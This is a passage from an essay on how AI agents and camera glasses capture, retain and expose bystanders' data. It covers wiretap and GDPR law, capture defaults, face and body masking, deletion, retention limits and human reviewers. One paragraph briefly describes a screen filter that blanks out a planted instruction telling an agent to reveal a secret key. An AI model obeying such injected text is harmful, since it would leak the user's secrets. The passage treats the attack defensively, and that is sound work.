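American law gives the bookkeeper very little protection from Ruth's agent. The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to someone's mailbox, but it lets the intended recipient of a message authorise access to that message. Ruth is the intended recipient of the bookkeeper's message, so she can let her agent read it even though the bookkeeper asked her to keep it confidential.

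Senders have a better case when a company scans mail on its way to the recipient. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims that Google had scanned Gmail messages for advertising, and rejected the idea that people without Gmail accounts consent by writing to somebody who has one. She later declined to let the claims proceed as a class action. Google settled another suit, brought for people without Gmail accounts, and agreed to stop scanning undelivered mail for advertising. An agent that opens delivered mail at the recipient's request is less likely to fall under the wiretap laws, though this becomes more likely if the provider also mines the mail for itself.

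In Europe, the bookkeeper has rights against Ruth's employer. The office is the controller of her work mailbox, so it needs a legal ground for letting an agent read the mail and has to inform correspondents. If the provider acts only on the office's instructions, it is a processor and needs a contract limiting what it may do. If it decides to train its own models on the mail, it becomes a controller for that use. Tom's message needs more care because the GDPR gives health data special protection. These rules limit what anyone other than Ruth can do with her email, but they don't let the bookkeeper forbid her to read it with software.

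### One dinner, two systems

Suppose Ruth has four friends to dinner and tells them her agent is transcribing the conversation so she can look up their recommendations later. Three don't mind. The fourth, Nora, wants to talk about her divorce and asks Ruth to switch the agent off, but Ruth leaves it on.

In the EU, the household exemption probably still covers Ruth, since she is at home with friends and keeps the transcript to herself. Nora's objection doesn't change that, because the exemption depends on the kind of activity, not on consent. If Ruth has left AI training on, Hamburg's regulator would say the exemption no longer applies. Whether or not the exemption covers Ruth, her provider has duties to Nora if it is a controller. It will struggle to argue that its interests outweigh Nora's when its own transcript contains her objection.

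Ruth's bigger problem is criminal law, which applies even where the GDPR doesn't. The CNPD warns that in Luxembourg, recording someone's voice without consent in a place closed to the public can bring a fine of €251 to €5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In France, the maximum is a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The French offence covers capturing and transmitting private speech as well as recording it, so deleting the audio after transcription may not help. French law presumes that people consent if they know about the recording and could object but don't. That presumption would cover the three other guests but not Nora.

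If the dinner is in New York, Ruth's own consent is enough, and Nora can only leave or stop talking. California requires Nora's consent if the conversation is confidential. Ruth could argue that it stopped being confidential when she announced the transcription, because Nora could no longer expect that nobody was recording. Nora would answer that she had refused and that Ruth should have stopped. The announcement strengthens Ruth's position in California, but it can't override a refusal in France.

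A host might ask the agent to keep transcribing but leave out everything Nora says. To do that, the agent would have to recognise her voice. In Illinois, where the law covers individuals as well as companies, that could require a written release from Nora, the one guest who has just refused. The transcript would also still include what the others say about her divorce. Switching the agent off avoids both problems.

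### Bans and the dispute over new rules

Some institutions are restricting smart glasses without waiting for national rules. Philadelphia's courts ban all smart glasses from their buildings, according to CNIL's compendium, and some exam rooms restrict them. In September, according to Soares, Hamburg's state parliament called for banning them on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools. The Dutch data protection authority has advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, and urges venue owners to ban them through house rules. House rules are easy to adopt and can be tailored to the venue, but to enforce them, someone at the door has to recognise the glasses.

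Other campaigns target sales. German law forbids some recording devices disguised as everyday objects. The campaign group HateAid argues that selling Meta's glasses is therefore a crime, and has filed a complaint (HateAid, *Big Brother is watching*, 2026). *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency sees no basis for a ban at present because a light shows when the glasses are recording. Hamburg's regulator found that people often can't see that light. The dispute is thus partly about whether people can see the light, which anyone can test, and only partly about whether the law needs changing.

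Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing facial recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible, agrees that safeguards are necessary but has said she is confident in the existing rules.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes rules written specifically for smart glasses. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues that people could livestream just as easily from a phone, and that earlier cameras caused similar alarm. Every state already has a law on recording conversations, and New York's courts ban both filming with phones and wearing smart glasses. She would fill specific gaps with narrow rules, such as a ban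 on accessories that hide the recording light, just as existing laws ban devices that jam police radar. ITIF also wants a comprehensive federal privacy law.

Ambrose is right that a rule about glasses would soon be out of date, and it would do nothing for Tom or the bookkeeper. But the recording laws she relies on leave large gaps. Most of them let any participant record without telling the others, and they don't cover silent pictures. They also depend on victims finding out, which is harder with camera glasses than with a phone. A federal privacy law, which ITIF supports, could close some of these gaps for every kind of agent, but Congress has not passed one.

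The GDPR already covers most of what these agents do, so the argument in Europe is more about enforcement. On 26 November, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

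## Deciding what to capture

If Ruth's glasses never photograph the courier, her provider needs no legal ground for his picture, and nobody can search for it, leak it or demand it with a warrant. The intelligence agencies' most lasting reform was also to collect less. But an agent that captures nothing is useless, so its makers have to decide how much of the day it should see and hear, and how it should handle bystanders who come into view.

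### From no capture to constant recording

The strictest setting stops all capture in certain places. Glasses can turn off their camera in a changing room, and a screen agent can ignore a messaging app. Neither the user nor the bystander has to remember anything. But locating the device is difficult. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues pointed out that satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another. This setting also wouldn't have helped the courier, who was on an ordinary pavement, unless the list of places included the clinic's doorstep.

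Under capture on command, the agent takes in data only when the user asks. Ruth's question about the bus led to one picture, which included the courier. Capture on command can still pick up bystanders, but it limits how often that happens.

A trigger starts a short recording when something the user chose in advance happens, such as a doorbell ringing. A camera that takes one frame a second for 12 hours produces 43,200 frames. If it records only when triggered, and makes 20 clips of ten seconds each, it produces 200 frames, less than 0.5% as many. But the agent still has to watch or listen all day to notice the trigger, and those 200 frames may be the ones with the most people in them. If the trigger is a voice, for example, nearly every clip will catch somebody talking.

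Some devices can't wait for a command or a trigger. Headsets that place virtual objects in a room need their cameras on all the time to track their own position. *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality* (O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues, 2022) argues that simple on/off controls for the camera therefore don't suit these headsets, and that limits should apply to what the device does with the images. Such a device can process all 43,200 frames and discard each one immediately.

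The loosest setting, continuous recording, keeps everything in case it proves useful. The courier on the pavement can't tell whether a camera records continuously or discards every frame, because only the software differs.

### Lights and sounds

Most camera glasses signal a recording with a small light. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the company widened its light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres after its first glasses, made it blink, and had the glasses stop capturing if someone covers it. The same document says the light comes on when the wearer saves or streams photos or videos. It stays off when the wearer asks the AI about something in view, except on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses launched in 2023, which are built so that the light comes on whenever the camera is used. If Ruth asked a newer pair about her bus, the courier would get no signal.

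Meta's reason is that people stop noticing a light that blinks all the time, and would then miss the recordings that matter most to them. That risk is real, but Meta divides the camera's uses by what the wearer intends, which leaves out the courier's interest in what the company does with his picture. For AI features with the light off, Meta promises steps "like removing key identifiable information", but doesn't say which information it removes or when.

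In a survey by Wang and colleagues, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers considered current recording lights sufficient, even when lit. Many complained that the lights are too small and easy to block. One designer they interviewed thought that two millimetres of tape would fool the software. Meta built its tamper detection to prevent that, but the interviews didn't test whether the tape would work.

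Sound was the most popular addition, with support from 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers, but it was less popular once people imagined using it. In the follow-up interviews, one glasses user called a sudden loud voice while they were taking a photo "so awkward". Another user asked, "I know, but can I stop it?", pointing out that with any kind of signal, people may know about a recording without being able to stop it.

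### Where wearers and bystanders disagree

Better signals wouldn't settle the disagreement that Wang and colleagues measured. They asked wearers and bystanders to consider six scenes in a street, a shopping centre, a meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. On a seven-point scale, wearers on average rated recording as reasonable in all six, from 5.9 in the street down to 4.2 in the gym. Bystanders were most worried in the gym and the hospital.

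The gaps between what bystanders wanted and what wearers would offer were also widest in the gym. They were about one point for control over sharing, 0.8 for asking permission first and 0.6 for explaining the purpose, so wearers were readier to explain themselves than to give up control. Familiarity with the glasses doesn't seem to bring the two sides together. Wearers who were more familiar with them worried less about privacy, while bystanders worried just as much regardless of familiarity.

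In the second part of the study, ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced glasses user, rated twelve safeguards. Automatic safeguards did best. Switching the camera off in sensitive places scored 6.8 out of 7 for privacy protection among the researchers and 6.0 among the users. A system that sends permission requests to bystanders' phones also scored well for privacy, but users gave it 2.6 for convenience. One user said that at a tourist site he would have to negotiate with a hundred people and would miss his picture.

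Wang and colleagues attribute the scores to four conflicts. A noticeable signal interrupts what people are doing. A tool for refusing capture leaves the work of protection to bystanders. Automatic protection takes decisions away from the wearer. A system for tracing misuse must store the wearer's real identity or bystanders' faces.

Preferences also depended on the place. For public spaces, 80% of participants chose a ring of light around the lens, and no user chose hand gestures. For places such as gyms and changing rooms, 60 to 70% chose automatic shut-off. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten people. Most respondents to the larger survey were university graduates. Even so, the results are a good reason not to use one setting everywhere.

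### Hiding faces and bodies

Glasses can also hide bystanders instead of warning them. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) presents SITARA, a prototype on a small, cheap computer that blurs faces as it captures them. *Artifact* (2026), which accompanies the code, describes how the device encrypts the original faces, can substitute synthetic ones to make the video look natural, and restores a real face only after that person explicitly agrees.

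*See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders about a similar design that protects everyone by default. The bystanders considered the protection essential and wanted stronger anonymisation. The wearers appreciated it but found the resulting pictures limiting, and wanted to turn the protection on only where it was relevant.

The bystanders had good reason to ask for more than a blurred face. A workmate may still recognise someone outside an addiction clinic by their courier's jacket. Umair, Dev and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRAGE* that software can also recognise people by their clothes, build and walk. Their system covers the whole body with a grey rectangle before the picture leaves the glasses. They tested it on 103 clips of 20 people, using a program that recognises people by their silhouettes. The program picked the right person 38% of the time from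 the original outlines, and 37% of the time when another tool replaced each body with a synthetic one inside nearly the same outline. With the rectangles, its accuracy fell to 11%, no better than chance, though a simpler matching method was still right 17% of the time.

The system can replace the rectangles with moving synthetic people, but this reveals more. To animate the figures, it sends simplified body movements to a cloud service. A program retrained on those movements picked the right person out of 50 about 26% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. That is far below the 90% it achieved with the original movements, but still too high to call the figures anonymous.

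Both systems have to find a person before they can hide him. On 16,507 frames from smart glasses, Umair and colleagues' system found 97.6% of the people they counted, and SITARA found 95.3% of the faces. But in clips with a single main subject, Umair and colleagues counted only that person. On this count, their system found 88.3% when the wearer's head was moving fast. When they counted everybody in view, including small figures in the background, it found 87.4%. The courier is a background figure. At 87.4%, a person in view for a minute at one frame a second would on average lack a proper mask in seven or eight frames, and one may be enough to recognise him.

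Masking also uses time and power. The prototype took about 21 seconds to process ten seconds of video and used 160 joules, compared with 60 for capture alone. Commercial glasses have specialised chips that should do better, but their batteries are small. One user told Wang and colleagues that her battery already ran out after four ten-minute videos.

Restoring the courier's face creates another problem, because the system can't ask his permission without working out who he is. The design by Umair and colleagues therefore computes a numerical template of each bystander's face and encrypts it, so that a trusted third party can later compare it with the templates of people who have registered. The courier hasn't registered, so he gains nothing, yet Ruth's phone holds an encrypted picture of him and a template of his face. Making the template may itself require his consent under a law like the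 one in Illinois. The NSA's masking of Ellen's name has the same weakness. A reversible mask may suit a family video, where people will want to see each other again, but an agent that only has to read a timetable has no reason to keep a recoverable picture of the courier.

### Signals from the bystander

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, give the bystander a way to ask for the blur. They programmed a phone to recognise three signals: a hand swiped across the face, a coded flash from a small lamp worn on the chest, and a message from a radio tag. To stop one person from signalling for another, the phone checks that the signal comes from the same distance as the face. They tried each combination of conditions 20 times per person:

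| Signal | Range | Delay | Success with six people moving about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 3 m | 0.15 to 0.3 seconds | 82.5% |
| Flashing lamp | 10 m | 0.6 to 0.75 seconds | 81.7% |
| Radio tag | 10 m | About 2 seconds | 90% |

The hand swipe needs no equipment, but in the test with six people moving, the phone reacted to a signal nobody had given in about 9% of trials. The lamp and the tag never caused a false reaction. Bright sunlight cut the lamp's success rate to 65% at ten metres. People in a small preliminary study preferred the tag because it is discreet. All three methods rely on the face detector, which needs a face at least about 20 pixels wide and falls behind when more than about eight people are in view.

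These results are respectable for a prototype, but faces stay visible until someone signals. The courier would have to know about the glasses, carry a tag the glasses can read, and use it within the seconds it takes to leave a building. No common standard for such signals exists. One participant interviewed by Wang and colleagues called gestures a way of "transferring the burden to the victim".

The same signals would work better for opting in than for opting out. If the glasses blurred every face until its owner signalled to appear, a missed signal would leave a willing person blurred instead of exposing an unwilling one. Friends could then choose to appear in a holiday video, and the strangers behind them would stay blurred without having to do anything.

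### Filtering the screen

Tom can't signal to Ruth's laptop by waving at it, so any protection for people whose information appears on a screen has to come from the software that passes the screen's contents to the model. *PerceptFence* describes a filter that does this. Suppose a screen shows a support ticket number, a secret access key, and a planted instruction to reveal the key. The filter lets the ticket number through but blanks out the key and the instruction before anything reaches the model. It also keeps the key out of the agent's memory and checks the model's answer in case the key got through.

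The prototype's designers tested its filter, which blanks out sensitive details, on 480 invented screens of the kind that software support staff see. They displayed the screens in a real browser, degraded the images to imitate a video call, and had a program read the text. The filter removed 889 of the 968 secrets and personal details that were still legible, or 92%. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that finds personal data, removed 58%. On types of screen set aside for the final test, the filter removed 97%, but it also lost almost a quarter of the words the agent needed for its task. The prototype doesn't capture live screens, so nobody knows how it would handle a message that pops up for half a second.

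Tom would probably get little help from it, because his message is an ordinary sentence about a scan on Thursday, and filters that follow fixed rules work best on details with a regular pattern. In another test, with deliberately disguised details, *PerceptFence* removed 83% of those made up of digits but only 15% of the other kinds, compared with 24% for Presidio. A simpler safeguard would be to let the agent capture only the window with the form in it. The chat would then never reach the model, so no program would have to recognize Tom's message as private.

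### Recall and Signal

Microsoft's Recall takes screenshots of whatever is on the screen, including what other people wrote. According to *PerceptFence*, early versions did not keep sensitive content out of the stored screenshots. After criticism from the public and security researchers, Microsoft added an optional filter for recognisable credentials, such as passwords. This filter protects the computer's owner more than the people who write to her. In 2025 the messaging service Signal made its Windows 11 app block Recall's screenshots by default to protect its own users.

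Apple's and Google's phone systems have since gained built-in agents that can read the screen to answer questions and carry out tasks. On 20 November 2026, Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind Signal, announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would restrict these agents as well. She objects that they copy messages out of the app to places Signal can't control, which endangers everyone in a conversation. On iOS 27, Apple's current phone system, Signal now prevents screenshots by default. On Android, it blocks capture when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off, but this exposes their contacts' messages along with their own.

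Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An agent may still be able to reach messages in other ways, such as through files already on the device. Signal can't yet offer the protection on macOS, Apple's desktop system, because, she says, the companies give developers no easy way to keep agents out without badly damaging the app. Agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, add a further difficulty because they often rely on accessibility settings, which are meant to help people use their devices but can give an agent access to many apps at once.

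Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple, documented way to exclude an app from all access by AI agents, including through files and notifications, without seriously impairing the app. She also asks the companies to publish how their agents obtain and process data. Signal's staff spent months on forensic work to learn this themselves, so her description of the agents is partly a reconstruction by one side of the dispute. The companies have said little in public. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google declined to comment and that Apple did not immediately respond, though Whittaker says Apple and Google are talking to Signal.

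Signal's block helps Tom because it works on Ruth's device without effort from either of them. If he had written to her on Signal and she had a Windows 11 laptop, Recall would not have captured his message unless she had turned the block off. If she had a Mac, he would not have had this protection. The exclusion that Whittaker wants would make the block more reliable, but it would still leave capture on in every app whose developer did not opt out. The FBI's experience with its search settings supports the opposite default, where an agent can read an app only after someone allows it.

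### The case for friction

Signal's block is a nuisance for iPhone owners who want to take an ordinary screenshot. Takhshid (2024), in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, argues that regulators should require some nuisance of this kind. By "privacy frictions" she means noticeable, tangible steps that alert bystanders to a wearable device and give them a chance to object, even if they make the product less smooth to use. A 2009 bill in the US Congress would have required a similar step, a shutter sound on phone cameras, but it didn't pass. Takhshid doubts that lights are enough, because bystanders may be blind or standing where they can't see them.

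One of Takhshid's examples is the Rewind Pendant, a recording necklace that was not yet on sale when she wrote. Its maker suggested storing only the voices of people who had agreed aloud. She thinks this could be an effective friction, but asks what would happen if a child were present. The device would have to guess the speaker's age from the voice, or the child would depend on the wearer's goodwill, as the boy at the school gate would depend on Ruth's.

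Under her proposal, a bystander who has had reasonable notice and doesn't object counts as having consented. She compares this with software sold in a sealed box, where a buyer who keeps the product may be bound by the terms inside. She acknowledges that critics call that kind of consent a fiction. The survey by Wang and colleagues partly supports these critics. About 35% of bystanders said they would simply accept recording in a work meeting, compared with 10 to 15% in the other settings. Pressure at work may explain the difference. If Tom says nothing when his manager walks in wearing camera glasses, his silence is poor evidence that he agrees to being recorded.

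Takhshid also limits her proposal to people whom the device interacts with or seeks information about. It would cover the boy but not the courier, who was only in the background. Her case for friction is stronger than her case for presumed consent and doesn't depend on it. A step that slows the wearer down, such as requiring Ruth to give the agent a reason before it records anyone, can protect people who never notice the device.

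### Off unless a task needs it

That suggests that every kind of agent should, by default, capture bystander content only when a stated task needs it. The user has to state the task before the capture, and "remember anything useful" is too broad to count. A task needs the content only if the task would fail without it. If the agent can't avoid taking in content the task doesn't need, it has to remove that content on the device before storing it, sending it or using it for anything else. The survey of 102 people by O'Hagan and colleagues supports deciding by task, since people's views on consent depended on what the headset was doing and who was wearing it.

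On Ruth's day, an agent following the rule would have turned the microphone off at the school gate, where she had given it nothing to do. It would have cropped the bus picture to the timetable and the screenshots to the form. The rule protects the bookkeeper less. An agent can sort some mail by sender and subject line, but it will sometimes have to open a message to know where it belongs, and her accusation would then reach the model. Her protection depends mostly on what the agent may keep and pass on.

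A strict default could easily fail blind users. Capture on command isn't enough for them, because a person who can't see a cyclist coming won't think to ask about one. The rule allows continuous sensing here because "warn me about obstacles" is a stated task that needs it, but the task doesn't require keeping a record of the cyclist. The user should be able to state such a task once, when setting up the device, since having to confirm every capture would burden a blind person far more than it would Ruth.

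Other assistive tasks need no data about bystanders. Meta's example is someone with a visual impairment asking where in a room they left their keys. Gao and colleagues describe a system that guides a blind person's finger around a printed form. In a trial with four blind people, 63% of the answers began in the right field and 44% stayed inside it. They also describe an indoor navigation aid, but sighted people took part in its route demonstrations. This is too little evidence to settle the details of a default, so providers should test their defaults with blind users first.

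Recognising friends is a harder case. To tell a blind wearer that Tom has walked in, the glasses would have to compare every face with his, which is close to what the German court objected to when the police checked every number plate. Tom could instead carry a tag like the one in *BLINDSPOT* that identifies him to the glasses, so they wouldn't have to measure strangers' faces. The idea is untested and Tom would have to carry the tag, but he knows the wearer and can decide for himself whether to do so.

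The rule protects people who notice no signal, because they don't have to react to anything. But they can't tell whether it is in force. A researcher interviewed by Wang and colleagues raised the same problem with automatic blurring, saying that people on camera would still feel uncomfortable because they wouldn't know about it. Lights are therefore still useful as a check. One design the pairs rated uses white for video, green for AI and orange for livestreaming, which would let Meta signal AI features without making them look like recordings. The colours would help only if all manufacturers used the same ones and the public learned them.

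Read literally, the rule would also forbid the detection that blurring depends on, because a program has to process a face to find it. The rule should permit detection solely for removal, provided that the device does the work itself, identifies nobody and keeps nothing about the face. Removal is still the weaker method, because detectors miss people. When the agent knows what it is looking for, it should keep only that part of the picture. Ruth may have to ask again if the program can't find the timetable, but that is better than keeping the courier in the picture because a detector missed them.

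## Deciding what to keep and for how long

Even under a strict rule on capture, an agent will pick up some bystander data, such as the bookkeeper's accusation. It can still repeat the accusation next year if it stores it and the stored copy hasn't expired by then.

Agents often store the same information several times. Suppose Tom had told Ruth about his scan on a video call while her agent was taking notes. The agent could keep his remark in five forms:

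| Form | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Raw recording | Tom's voice, his hesitation and everything else on the call |
| Transcript | His words, with a label for the speaker |
| Summary | "Tom away Thursday, hospital scan" |
| Numerical representation | A list of numbers that places his remark near others about illness |
| Long-term memory | "Tom has a health problem", which he never said |

The numerical representation, or embedding, lets an agent search by meaning. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Nobody can read Tom's remark from its list, but anyone who compares that list with the one for "hospital appointment" can tell what the remark was about.

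If Ruth deletes the recording, the other four forms remain. They are easier to search than an hour of audio, and the sensitive part is explicit in the last two lines of text.

### What full deletion requires

When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT, it told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that "Deleting a chat doesn't erase its memories" and that they had to delete the memory itself. A memory summary can still outlive the deleted chat by up to 30 days, as Rojas (2026) reports from OpenAI's help pages in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*. Memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains, so the bookkeeper's accusation could end up in memory too. Business users can now review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) warns that this summary "may not include everything ChatGPT can remember or reference",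 so even a user who wants to remove every trace of Tom can't be sure of finding them all.

To delete his remark completely, the agent needs a record of which recordings and messages each summary, embedding and memory came from. A program can then start at the deleted call and follow the links to everything made from it. Without that record, the program has to search for the remark by its wording or meaning, and it will miss a note that says only "keep Thursday light for Tom".

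Some of what the program finds will mix information about Tom with other material, such as a summary that covers his scan, a budget and two other callers. The cleanest way to remove Tom is to rewrite such a summary from the other sources, but the agent can't do that if it has already deleted them. It then has to cut the lines about Tom or delete the whole summary. An agent that writes a separate short note on each matter avoids much of this trouble.

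When the agent uses a memory to answer a question, it copies the text into a new conversation, which the provider may store on its own servers. OpenAI removes deleted chats with Codex, its coding agent, from the user's view immediately and from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. A provider can't simply remove Tom's data from a model after training it on the conversation, so it has to exclude his data before training.

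### How retention sets the size of the store

Suppose someone wearing camera glasses passes 300 people a day and her agent makes a record of each. If the agent deletes each record after a fixed number of days, the total number of records will level off at 300 times that number of days.

| Kept for | Records in the store |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 600 |
| 30 days | 9,000 |
| 5 years | about 547,500 |

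The American agencies' usual limit for keeping messages nobody has reviewed is five years. The largest store will cover fewer than half a million different people, because the wearer passes many of them repeatedly. Those people are more exposed, since hundreds of sightings of the courier would show his rounds, his habits and any change in them. A thief who breaks into the store, or a police officer with a warrant, gets whatever it holds that day.

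A provider can keep records longer than its advertised limit. If it takes another 30 days to clear deleted records from its systems, a two-day limit leaves up to 9,600 records on its servers, though the user can access only 600 of them.

Exceptions can also outnumber the records kept under a short limit. If the agent keeps one record in a hundred for five years, those three a day add up to 5,475, about nine times the number of ordinary records it holds. A 30-day limit on the same exceptions would reduce that to 90.

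### ChatGPT's Computer History

OpenAI added Computer History to ChatGPT's Mac app on 13 August 2026 and extended it to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK a week later. The feature gives ChatGPT a running record of what the user does, so she can ask where she left off before lunch. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the feature logs clicks, typing, shortcuts and switches between apps through the Mac's accessibility functions. Computer History takes no screenshots and records no sound.

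Those functions can also pass on the text in a window, including other people's messages. The app regularly sends the logged events to OpenAI's servers, where a model summarizes them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe* reports that the event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, and that OpenAI says it doesn't keep the events after processing or train on them. The summaries stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. If ChatGPT later uses a summary in a conversation, its contents go to OpenAI with the request, and OpenAI may train models on them, depending on the user's settings.

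The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* found a new summary every ten minutes. The one he describes is just under 700 words long. Under a heading for important context, it lists a colleague by name because the two had briefly exchanged messages. ChatGPT answered correctly when he asked about that conversation. At one summary of this length every ten minutes, an eight-hour day of steady work would produce 48 files with about 33,000 words. A year of 230 working days would produce about 11,000 files, while the raw log would never cover more than two days.

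The summaries also have weaker protection than the log. Kaspersky, which sells security software, explains in its post *Dear diary* that only ChatGPT and apps with special permission can open the raw events, while any app on the Mac can open the summaries. The summaries are unencrypted text files, which lets the user read and correct them, but OpenAI could let users do that in the app and still encrypt the files.

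Computer History replaced Chronicle, an experimental feature that took screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the feature deleted screenshots older than six hours only "while Chronicle is running" and, like Computer History, kept its text memories in unencrypted files. OpenAI's software now captures less because it records events instead of pictures. This helps Tom less than it seems to, because a summary in either design can include the sentence about his scan.

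OpenAI leaves most of the protection of other people to the user. She has to turn Computer History off while communicating with them unless they have expressly consented beforehand. The MacStories reviewer doubts that many users will do so, even though pausing takes only a click. On a business account, an administrator must enable the feature and the employee must then opt in, but the software doesn't request Tom's consent. Kaspersky points out that the summary could preserve his message even if he had set it to disappear. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the user can erase single entries, the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the entire history. To erase the entries about Tom, she has to remember that he was in the window, and he can't remind her if he doesn't know about the feature.

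### Meeting notes and deleted audio

Two OpenAI features for meetings delete the audio but keep text made from it. ChatGPT's record mode deletes the audio immediately after transcribing it and keeps transcripts and summaries for as long as the organisation's administrator decides, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. The newer Meetings plugin deletes the audio once the notes are ready and saves the summaries, which the user can share with her team, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Joshua Berkowitz notes on his blog that, on some plans, record-mode transcripts may help train models if the user has that setting on. Her choice then also applies to what everyone else said in the meeting.

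Deleting the audio is worthwhile because nobody can then replay Tom's voice, measure it to identify him or study his tone. But deletion also removes evidence that could expose errors in the summary. If Tom said he was taking his father for a scan and the notes list Tom as the patient, the recording would have shown the mistake. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼* (2026), a Chinese technology site's test of Computer History, cautions that compression may lose details and that the model may draw wrong conclusions when it writes or uses a memory.

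It is better to let notes about bystanders expire along with the recording than to keep every recording in case somebody disputes the notes. Keeping them all would expose everyone the notes described correctly. Ruth can keep the meeting's decisions, which the participants can check from memory, without keeping a permanent note on Tom's health.

### Strangers who review the recordings

Stored recordings are also useful for improving the product, so strangers may end up watching the bystanders in them. On 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. They interviewed workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labelled data to train Meta's AI. The workers described seeing people undress, use the bathroom, have sex and enter credit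 card details, according to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in March that one worker said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies."

Accounts differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune describes people who opt in to sharing data for training, while WeeTracker reports the investigation's claim that users can't disable the AI feature that collects the data. Either way, someone who undressed in front of a partner's glasses on the nightstand had no setting to change.

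Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). This stops Sama's staff from seeing new footage, but another contractor could do the same work. Meta's promise to remove key identifying information from what its AI features process wouldn't solve the problem either, since a naked person in a living room would still be visible with their face blurred. In September, Fortune (2026) described a lawsuit that challenges Meta's claims that it designed the glasses for privacy and that users control their data. The amended complaint also refers to "bystanders", people who were recorded but had not bought or used the glasses.

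Text gets similar treatment. Ferreira (2026) writes in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain personal information. OpenAI says it limits access to authorised people who need it, trains them in privacy and logs what they open. These are useful controls against snooping. OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review, but Tom can't follow that advice because he didn't enter anything.

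Providers have a fair argument for some human review. If glasses misread a road sign to a blind wearer, somebody has to find out why. But the provider can pay volunteers to record similar scenes, or ask the wearer to submit only the clip of the error, with the people removed first. Both cost more than using stored everyday recordings, but providers should pay the difference and keep bystander data out of training and review by default.

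### Two days unless a task needs more

Data an agent collects about bystanders through a camera, microphone, screen or mailbox should expire automatically within two days. The same deadline should apply to every summary, embedding and memory made from that data. The agent should keep any of this longer only for a reason that comes from a task the user has stated, and it should record that reason with an end date.

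The two-day limit is a judgement rather than a research finding. It gives the user time to return to yesterday's work, and Computer History shows that a product can function without keeping raw data any longer. Many tasks need the data for much less time. For example, the courier's picture has no use once Ruth knows which bus to take.

The retention period has to run from the moment of capture. Agents may rewrite their memories to keep them short, and if each rewrite started a new two-day period, Tom's scan could stay in the store forever. A late starting date also lets the American agencies' five-year limit last almost six years.

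The default should also depend on where the data came from, not on whether a program recognises it as private, because filters often miss an ordinary sentence like Tom's. If everything from the call expires unless a task needs it, a mistake deletes a note Ruth could have used instead of exposing Tom. The user's own choices can't replace this default, because the agent makes many of the decisions about what to keep. A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries found that the AI had initiated most of them, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). Those entries often contained personal or psychological information, though the study covered users, not the people around them.

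For Ruth's staffing plan, the agent could keep "Tom away Thursday" until Friday and delete the mention of the hospital. It shouldn't be able to extend a deletion deadline on its own, since a language model can write a plausible reason for keeping almost anything.

The limit applies to the agent's copies, not to Ruth's own mailbox. Ruth may also deliberately tell the agent something, such as that Nora is allergic to nuts. The agent has good reason to remember that for future dinners, and it can ask Ruth once a year whether she still needs it.

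### Users who need a long memory

An agent that deletes every conversation after two days may be useless to a man with memory loss. When he sets it up, he could tell it to keep what his carers and family say about his treatment, and they could agree to this because they know him. It can store a plumber's promise to come back on Tuesday until the plumber returns. But the man may not know in advance what he will forget, so two days could be too short for him. A 30-day default would serve him better, but the agent would then hold fifteen times as much data, which is a reason to offer it for a documented need and not as a convenience setting for everyone.

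Most office users can keep less. In the Chinese test, the reviewer wanted the name of a shop mentioned on a web page he had closed without saving. Computer History hadn't stored the page, but ChatGPT used the activity record to work out when he had been browsing, found the address in his browser's history and reopened the page. Ruth's agent could likewise store the location and date of Tom's message and reopen it only when a task requires it. If Tom has deleted the message by then, the agent won't find it. That record still reveals that he wrote to her, and the method is slow, with searches in the test often taking five or six minutes, but it avoids creating a second copy that Tom can't delete.

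### Orders to preserve evidence

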